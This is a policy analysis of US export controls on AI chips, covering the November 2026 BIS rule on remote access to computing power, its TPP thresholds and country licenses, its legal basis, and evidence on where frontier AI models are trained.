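Deals can also make policy harder to predict. Microsoft announced its GB300 licenses in November 2025 even though Trump had said that Nvidia's top chips wouldn't leave the United States, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The Commerce Department had already approved the licenses in September, so a company that relied on Trump's statement would have planned for the wrong policy.

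Negotiation was better than the general program at getting chips to the Gulf and winning concessions from the UAE. It was probably worse at keeping the chips secure, because BIS gave up standard reports and agreed-upon inspections without publishing anything equivalent. Washington also loses some leverage with each delivery. The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 gives BIS a chance to make regular reports and site visits a condition of renewal.

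## When does renting computing power need a license?

Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a US license to send AI chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A data center that already has its chips needs a license before it starts renting them out in this way. Before that date, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia without breaking US law.

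### How renting escaped the controls

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export if the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

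This advice became much more important in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the headquarters test to its chip controls. Under section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, a supplier needed a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere "for an entity" if that entity or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere. Such a company needed a license to equip its own data center in Frankfurt, but a German company could buy the same chips without one and rent them to it. In the same rule, BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls, and it asked for public comments on what to do.

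Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to new data centers that rented computing power to Chinese companies, but also suspects that some of the chips were illegally sent on to China. Import figures can't show how many chips stayed in those data centers and how many went on to China.

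On May 13, 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement on AI training. Under the statement, a supplier could need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model would serve a weapons program or a military-intelligence user. The statement applied older end-use rules to AI training and did not restrict ordinary commercial training. In guidance that month, BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power and cool roughly 7,000 H100s.

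The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also created doubt about the headquarters test. The rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and companies asked whether BIS still applied it. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, that exports "to entities headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country, even if they were located elsewhere, had required a license since November 17, 2023, and still did.

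Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to close the gap by extending export controls to remote access. He said remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. BIS had argued for the bill, and the House passed it, but it has not become law.

BIS released its own rule in mid-November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Only the diversion would clearly have broken the earlier rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves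 to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS had been considering the problem for three years, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

### What section 744.24 covers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a license under it if all of these are true:

- The goods are AI chips under 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, or related items, software or technology. High-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090, is not included.
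- They are going to a data center outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there.
- The supplier has knowledge of this.

No license exception applies unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. It can also tell a supplier directly that a shipment needs a license.

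The January 2025 rule restricted only the training of the most advanced models at approved data centers. The new control applies whether the customer trains models or runs them. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that either use could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation."

Data centers in the United States are outside the control because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, while renting 800 in Norway would require one. The computing power is just as useful to the customer in either place, though BIS might defend the difference because US authorities can investigate an American data center more easily. Other rules, such as those on support for weapons programs, could still apply.

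### Counting to 12 million

A data center may contain far more than 12 million TPP without needing a license, because only the computing power available to the restricted companies counts. The sums are simple for an H100, at about 15,824 TPP, and for a B300, a much newer Nvidia chip that National Law Review puts at about 54,000:

| Chips provided to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
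|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 700 × 15,824 = 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s | 800 × 15,824 = 12.7 million | Yes |
| 200 B300s | 200 × 54,000 = 10.8 million | No |
| 250 B300s | 250 × 54,000 = 13.5 million | Yes |

In standard servers of eight, 94 H100 servers stay just below the threshold and 95 exceed it.

Whether the requirement applies can depend on the exact version of the chip. Nvidia sells the B300 generation in racks of 72 chips under the name GB300. At 54,000 TPP per chip, three racks total 11.7 million TPP, and a fourth would trigger the requirement. But Nvidia's published speeds for the GB300 version work out to about 60,000 TPP per chip, which brings three racks to 13 million, enough to trigger it. A supplier that used the figure for the wrong version could miss the requirement.

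WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low." It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer acquire each year without a license. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the rule controlled model weights.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, and the threshold has no minimum duration. On a literal reading, renting a Chinese company 800 H100s for one afternoon needs a license, but renting it 700 for five years doesn't.

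It is also unclear whether the operator has to add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data center. Each has 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "companies" in one passage and for "an entity" in another. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company, while most other law firms use the plural. A careful operator would count all these customers together and perhaps limit their total to about 750 H100s.

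An operator cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. If a company has 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka and offers them to a Chinese customer as one pool, the total is 15.8 million TPP, whereas two sites operating separately would have 7.9 million each. Large cloud companies usually connect their data centers, so they may have to count Chinese customers across a whole region or worldwide.

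A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and connect the two sets of chips itself. The operators might not know about each other. The definition seems to be about how the data centers work together, so it's uncertain whether a link made only by the customer would count.

### Who counts as the customer?

The words "or for" extend the control to intermediaries. Holland & Knight reports that the preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, applies the control to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a D:5 company, help train them, or provide models to such a company.

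A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese bank clearly falls within the preamble's description. It is less clear whether the description covers a French developer that trains its own model on 1,000 H100s in Norway and later sells copies to hundreds of companies, one of them Chinese. Under a literal reading, providing the model to the Chinese buyer might be enough to meet the description, and the company that supplied the Norwegian data center's chips would have to consider the French developer's sales. BIS may not have intended this, but suppliers have reason to ask for a clearer rule.

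How ownership affects the license requirement is also open to dispute. The requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but BIS also expects data centers to check whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so that companies can't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Holland & Knight thinks this may broaden the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group even more broadly, including companies located in a D:5 country.

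The difference would matter to an American carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai that rented 1,000 H100s in Germany. Under the headquarters test, the subsidiary is American and no license is needed, but under Jones Day's description it is a restricted customer. The wording of BIS's summary supports the headquarters test.

### What suppliers and operators have to find out

A server maker normally cannot see who rents its machines after delivery, so BIS expects it to get information from the data center about how it checks its customers, and to be able to give that information to BIS. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the server maker has knowledge of a forbidden use unless it resolves the red flag before going ahead.

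Under this presumption in section 744.24, a supplier that can't find out who a data center's customers are has to assume the worst. It therefore has a strong reason to refuse a sale to a data center that keeps its customers secret, even if they are all legitimate, such as Norwegian hospitals. This is a considerable change from the usual position, under which a supplier of parts for a Chinese supercomputer in 2022 might have had no reason to suspect its distributor's unnamed customer.

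Operators may be reluctant to share customer lists, especially with a supplier that also sells cloud services. As law firms quote it, the requirement covers the checks and their results, so a supplier could perhaps accept a signed statement that no customer has restricted owners. But a statement from an operator that wants the chips is weak evidence, and BIS has not published a standard for "sufficient."

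The license requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a data center operator in Osaka lawfully buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese game company. BIS treats this change of end use as an in-country transfer, so the operator must get a license first. WilmerHale notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators are not exempt.

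Suppliers that ship without a license generally have to tell operators that a later change to a restricted use will require a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Suppliers must also tell recipients to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

Enforcing this against a Japanese company with no American business would be hard, but the company would probably want more chips later. BIS could then refuse it licenses or put it on the Entity List.

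Operators that were already providing more than the threshold when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS warned that operators without a license will "face future export restrictions," but WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. The legal basis for requiring a license is less clear for a data center that received its chips lawfully and has changed nothing since than it is for a new shipment.

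### The exception for recommendations

A Chinese online retailer can rent any number of chips abroad without triggering section 744.24 if it uses them only for a "commercial recommender system." The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The party relying on the exception has to file a report with BIS.

A retailer that rents 5,000 H100s in Norway to decide which shoes to show each visitor would qualify for the exception. It would lose the exception if it also used the chips at night to train a chatbot or to write descriptions of the shoes. Systems that incorporate generative models don't qualify either.

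BIS argued that recommendation systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable about the software, but the same chips can run different software within minutes, and the operator often can't see the change. Some newer recommendation systems also use the design of large language models, so even an honest company may struggle to tell whether its system is generative.

### An older test that may catch smaller customers

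A license may be required even below 12 million TPP, because BIS also used the preamble to interpret the 2023 headquarters test broadly, and that test has no TPP threshold. BIS wrote that chips are "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country if that entity is the direct or indirect purchaser, or the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. A primary user uses more than half of the total computing power.

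On that reading, the two tests can give different answers for the same number of chips:

| H100s in the data center | H100s used by one Chinese company | License under section 744.23 (more than half)? | License under section 744.24 (above 12 million TPP)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 700 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

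Nvidia seems to have had a similar limit in mind before BIS published the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia told data center operators in early November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that followed this instruction could still violate section 744.24, as the fourth row of the table shows.

BIS says the 2023 control always meant this and advises companies that violated it to submit a "voluntary self disclosure." National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing power delivered as a service. The word "for" gives BIS some support because it is broader than "to." But BIS's own example was a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, which would receive the chips itself. In 2023, BIS also described rented access as a problem it was still considering, and its May 2026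 guidance described exports "to" the restricted companies.

The narrower reading was therefore reasonable, and BIS would find it hard to show that companies should have known their reading was wrong. Companies must still decide whether to disclose old contracts, which may reduce a penalty but could also lead BIS to treat those contracts as violations.

### Licenses for five more countries

The rule separately requires a license for AI chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This requirement applies to any end use and any quantity. For example, a supplier needs a license to send a single H100 server to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, even if the hospital will never rent the server to anyone. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are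 and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

The requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there. For example, Microsoft would not need a license under this part of the rule to receive 10,000 chips in Malaysia, but section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft rented too many of them to Chinese companies.

In return for the exemption, the supplier has to send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. BIS will learn where these chips have gone sooner than it would have from the half-yearly reports in the Data Center VEU program. But the monthly reports do not have to list the data center's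 cloud customers.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for licenses to buy the same chips. BIS could argue that it has more power over an American company than over a new Malaysian one. A large Malaysian company with good security has an equally good argument against the exemption, which depends on nationality and sets no security standard.

The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new chip license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

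### What the rule replaced

The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the country tiers, the export control on model weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the license exceptions for allied companies and small orders. It also removed Data Center VEU, but the general VEU program remains. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE keeps its separate list of approved recipients.

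BIS abolished advance approval for data centers on the same day it began requiring licenses for five countries with large or growing data center industries. Each supplier to a trustworthy operator in Singapore must now apply for its own license, although BIS could use the applications to set conditions on security and customers.

Section 744.24 has more in common with the 2022 supercomputer control, which also depended on what a supplier knew about a computing site:

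| | Supercomputer control, 2022 | Section 744.24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Knowledge that goods will go into a supercomputer | Knowledge that a data center provides, or will provide, enough computing power to restricted companies |
| Measure | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | More than 12 million aggregate TPP available to those companies, across linked sites |
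| Location | China at first, later Macau and the rest of D:5 | Any country except the United States |
| Goods | Many ordinary chips, computers and components | AI chips, computers containing them, and related items |
| Who is liable | Mainly the supplier of each part | The supplier, and the operator or owner if the use changes later |
| Review | Presumption of denial | Case by case |

The new measure suits AI much better, because it counts low-precision arithmetic and has no volume limit. The threshold is also lower. About 758 H100s reach 12 million TPP, and their combined speed at 64 bits is about 51 petaflops, half of what the supercomputer definition requires.

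The 2022 control is stronger in one respect, because a supplier can usually tell that a supercomputer is in China and the computer won't move, whereas a data center's customers can change every hour.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS writes the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend that power to a service, providing computing power, even when the provider is a foreign company. BIS had long advised that this service was outside the EAR. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggested that it thought it needed a new law.

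BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips, because the license requirement depends on what a supplier's customer will do with them, as under any end-use control. BIS had also restricted remote use of supercomputers through license conditions since at least the 2000s, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls." Legal 500 notes that the rule narrows the older advice without entirely overturning it, so renting out ordinary servers, for example, remains outside the control.

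This answer is convincing for new shipments. It is weaker for chips that a foreign operator already owns, because calling a new rental contract a "transfer" lets BIS control a service in practice. The EAR define a transfer to include a change of end use, so the argument has a basis in the regulations, but it is less certain that Congress meant the word to go that far. BIS has the weakest case against existing rentals, where neither the chips nor their use has changed.

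A court may not decide the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export control functions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A company could still claim that BIS exceeded its statutory power, or make that argument in its defense if BIS penalized it. Many companies that depend on American chips would rather apply for a license than challenge BIS in court.

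The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement within the administration over whether to issue the rule.

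### Early reactions

Industry's first public response came mostly through law firms advising clients. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data center operators and cloud providers. Katten warned companies that finance data centers as well as those that run them. In *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes that the older rules arguably left remote access open, whereas BIS claims they never did.

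Before the rule, the main complaint in Congress was that the controls were too weak. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. Lawler's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. Its supporters could argue that a statute is still needed to settle the question of authority, while opponents can now say that BIS has already dealt with the problem.

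None of the five governments had made a widely reported response to the rule by early December. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could help Malaysia argue for faster licenses and help BIS find data centers with more chips than their known customers need.

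BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, which are due by January 18, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). January 18 is a federal holiday, which may be why National Law Review gives January 19. BIS does not appear to have amended the rule in its first two weeks. It has published instructions for the reports that the exemptions require, which may change, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

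## Do these controls decide where frontier AI is trained?

Export controls on AI data centers could keep advanced chips out of particular places, change where companies build data centers, or change where developers train the most capable models. Any of these effects can occur without the others. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia because it can't buy Nvidia's best chips at home, the controls have moved that company's training without changing what any American company does.

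The controls have kept most of the best chips out of China, and they probably explain much of the training that Chinese developers do in Southeast Asia. There is little evidence that they have affected where American developers train. Those developers use the largest known clusters, which are in the United States.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. In late 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The five with the most computing power are all American. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, *Huawei Horinger* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE* give estimates for three sites abroad:

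| Site | Owner of the chips | H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 | 473 |
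| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | 0 (under construction) | 0 |

Few operators publish such numbers, so the researchers usually have to infer them. They count cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much power, a building can handle. Then they work out which chips the owner probably had at the time and how many of them that power could run. For example, a standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and the method adds 14 percent for other computing equipment:

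10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW per chip

50,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 34,000 chips

This matches the published estimate for the first two buildings at DayOne Nusajaya, which have 50 megawatts.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80 percent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gaps in coverage are more serious. The database covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2026, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites in it are in the United States. Epoch AI can easily miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and it often can't tell who uses the ones it finds.

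A country's share of the database is therefore not its share of the world's computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites separate Epoch estimates that gave the United States about 70 percent and China about 15 percent. It also reports a Chinese industry conference's figure for China of 788 exaflops at 16 bits in June 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s, roughly half of what Colossus 2 has now. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centers for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

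Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But its *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track where the chips are or who uses them. American cloud companies often build abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. All five are American or belong to American companies. The estimates don't divide this computing power by country, so they don't show how much of it was in places where the export rules apply.

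### Chips that don't reach China

Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips. It has almost 14 percent as much electricity as Colossus 2 but about 5 percent as much computing power. Each megawatt supports about 40 percent as much computing because the chips are less efficient. More power plants would help, but Huawei still couldn't make enough chips.

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. If these estimates are roughly right, the controls have greatly affected what Chinese data centers contain.

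The controls haven't kept all restricted chips out of China. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into the country through Malaysia. A gigawatt data center needs about $26 billion of servers and networking equipment, so $3 billion would equip about 115 megawatts, or less if smugglers charge more than the normal price. That is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Other smuggling routes would add to the total, and the ownership estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

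Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*. The US bars those chips from China, but even if the claim is true, the companies could have rented the chips abroad, which was apparently lawful at the time.

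Chinese policy, as well as US policy, may now be keeping some American chips out of Chinese data centers. When the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would approve H200 sales to China, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* reports that they leased the data centers from non-Chinese owners. Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China.

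The timing and Chinese developers' clear motive both suggest that the controls caused at least part of the increase. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects these developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. But the newspaper relied on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters' account of its report doesn't give the number of chips, so it's hard to know whether the companies did most of their training abroad or only some of it.

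The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated the scale. In October 2026 it projected that remote access to data centers abroad would provide 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that would be in Southeast Asia:

0.24 × 0.75 = 18 percent of China's total

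Before the November rule, the institute forecast that the share from remote access would reach 31 percent by the end of 2027.

Much of this activity is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The DayOne Nusajaya campus there grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, about seven times as many as Huawei has at Horinger. That is enough to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole campus would need about five days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the January 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights.

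The campus's users are not public. Its operator, DayOne, got 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one company, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. DayOne's two largest customers together accounted for 84 percent. In October 2026, a month before BIS restricted such rentals, DayOne obtained another $3.67 billion in financing for its Johor sites.

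ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* doubts that Chinese developers can use remote chips for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel. A reader who commented on ChinaTalk disputes this and seems right, since the chips have to exchange data quickly with one another during training, but not with the developers in China. The reader suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a bigger barrier.

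### Why build there?

The controls can explain why a Chinese company looked for chips outside China, but not why it chose Johor, because until November 2026 it could also have rented Nvidia chips in Japan or Norway.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models what makes a data center profitable in different countries. It finds that how soon a data center can get electricity matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value.

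Arithmetic supports their view on energy prices. If electricity is two cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper in one country than in another, a data center using a gigawatt all year saves about $175 million by being there. Epoch estimates that building and equipping such a data center costs about $38 billion, so the annual saving is less than half a percent of that cost.

**Land and construction.** Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* quotes an executive at Castrol, which supplies the data center industry, as saying that lower construction costs were one reason for new projects in the region. But buildings, land and utility works make up only $12 billion of the $38 billion. For a 100-megawatt site, cutting these costs by 20 percent would save $240 million, less than half of what a year's delay would cost.

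The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so any preference they have for building at home will affect where much of the world's computing capacity is located. The Gulf states are unusual in being able to afford a comparable site.

**Customers.** Johor is close to Singapore and well connected to undersea cables. It has 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centers, according to the government. Alibaba's cloud business has three data centers in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur. Demand from China may have mattered more to DayOne than anything else on this list, and US controls increased that demand.

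**Home-country preference.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in Iowa in August 2022, two months before BIS adopted its first AI chip rule. Developers have good reasons to train near their engineers, investors and largest suppliers, under laws they know. The geographic limits in the January 2025 rule can't explain why American companies kept so much training at home, because BIS never enforced them.

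Export controls could also affect the choice of a site through licensing delays. A data center that is ready but has to wait six months for chip licenses loses income, just as it would while waiting for electricity. On the Carnegie estimate, that delay would cost an American-style 100-megawatt site around $250 million. Quick and predictable licensing would reduce that cost, whatever security conditions came with it.

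The Gulf depends more on US decisions than Johor did, because suppliers have needed US licenses to ship AI chips there since 2023. Without US approval, companies could not have planned Stargate UAE around Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that, despite US approval, the site still had no computing power in service, but would have 200 megawatts in December. It projected one gigawatt by early 2028, with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 has now. OpenAI is expected to use the site, but approval to install chips doesn't determine whether it will train models there or only run them.

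### How could anyone measure the effect?

A good test would compare otherwise similar places under different export rules, before and after the rules changed. No known published study has done this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled what drives a data center's returns, but did not test whether export controls affect where frontier AI is trained.

The October 2023 rule introduced license requirements for the Gulf but not for many other countries, yet comparing the two groups is a weak test of whether the controls affect where AI is trained. Demand for AI chips was growing rapidly at the time, and the Gulf states had far more money to spend than most of the other countries.

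The November 2026 rule offers better evidence. BIS had planned to cover seven countries, according to a report by The Information that 황 cites, but left Norway and South Africa off the final list. Researchers could compare those two with the five countries that BIS kept. The comparison would be rough, since BIS may have dropped Norway and South Africa because their data centers posed less risk.

A comparison within Johor would be more convincing. American-headquartered companies don't need the new country license for Malaysia, while their local competitors do, although both use the same power grid, land and cables. A researcher could calculate:

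effect of the license = change in building by non-American companies − change in building by American companies

This would remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a power shortage. It wouldn't remove the effect of the new limits on renting to Chinese companies, which hurt operators with many Chinese customers most, so the researcher would need to compare companies that had few Chinese customers before the limits.

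The comparison's starting date would also need care. Reuters reported on November 12, four days before BIS released the rule, that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, according to 황. Starting the comparison that month would make this rush look like normal demand and exaggerate any later decline. Results will also take time to appear, because a data center that opens in 2027 may have been under construction since 2025. Chip orders and loans should respond sooner.

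The evidence so far is mainly forecasts. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects slower AI investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to learn how licensing will work.

The effect on training itself would be harder to measure, because developers rarely say where they trained a model. Poleg's chart based on Epoch's database shows that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models. But the chart assigns each model to its developers' countries, so a model that ByteDance trained in Johor would count as Chinese.

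### Does training need a single site?

Rules for individual data centers work best if a developer has to train a model in a single data center. That was a reasonable assumption when BIS wrote the first rules, but it has since weakened.

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each work on part of the data and then combine their corrections to the model before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of 16-bit corrections takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. If two distant sites had to exchange a set every 20 seconds, each would need to send:

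16 trillion bits ÷ 20 seconds = 800 billion bits per second

A large cloud company can build such a link, but most others would struggle to. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centers over its own network.

Other researchers have tried to make sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In experiments with small language models, eight groups did as well as fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate, the two sites in the example would need 1.6 billion bits per second, which a good commercial internet connection can carry.

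Results on small models may not hold for the largest ones. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries, using about a trillion word fragments:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a thousandth of the January 2025 rule's threshold. Training over the open internet worked, but at a scale too small to have concerned BIS.

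Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Machines that only generate attempts can be far from the ones that adjust the weights, because they need a fresh copy of the weights only from time to time and send back mostly text. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train a 32-billion-weight model on computers around the world. Larger developers have also shifted resources to reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computing power on this stage as on the initial training.

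Much of a developer's computing power doesn't go to training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and development and running models for users, while research and development had a larger share in 2024. Most of the research and development share in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power. The rest of the work could take place at many sites.

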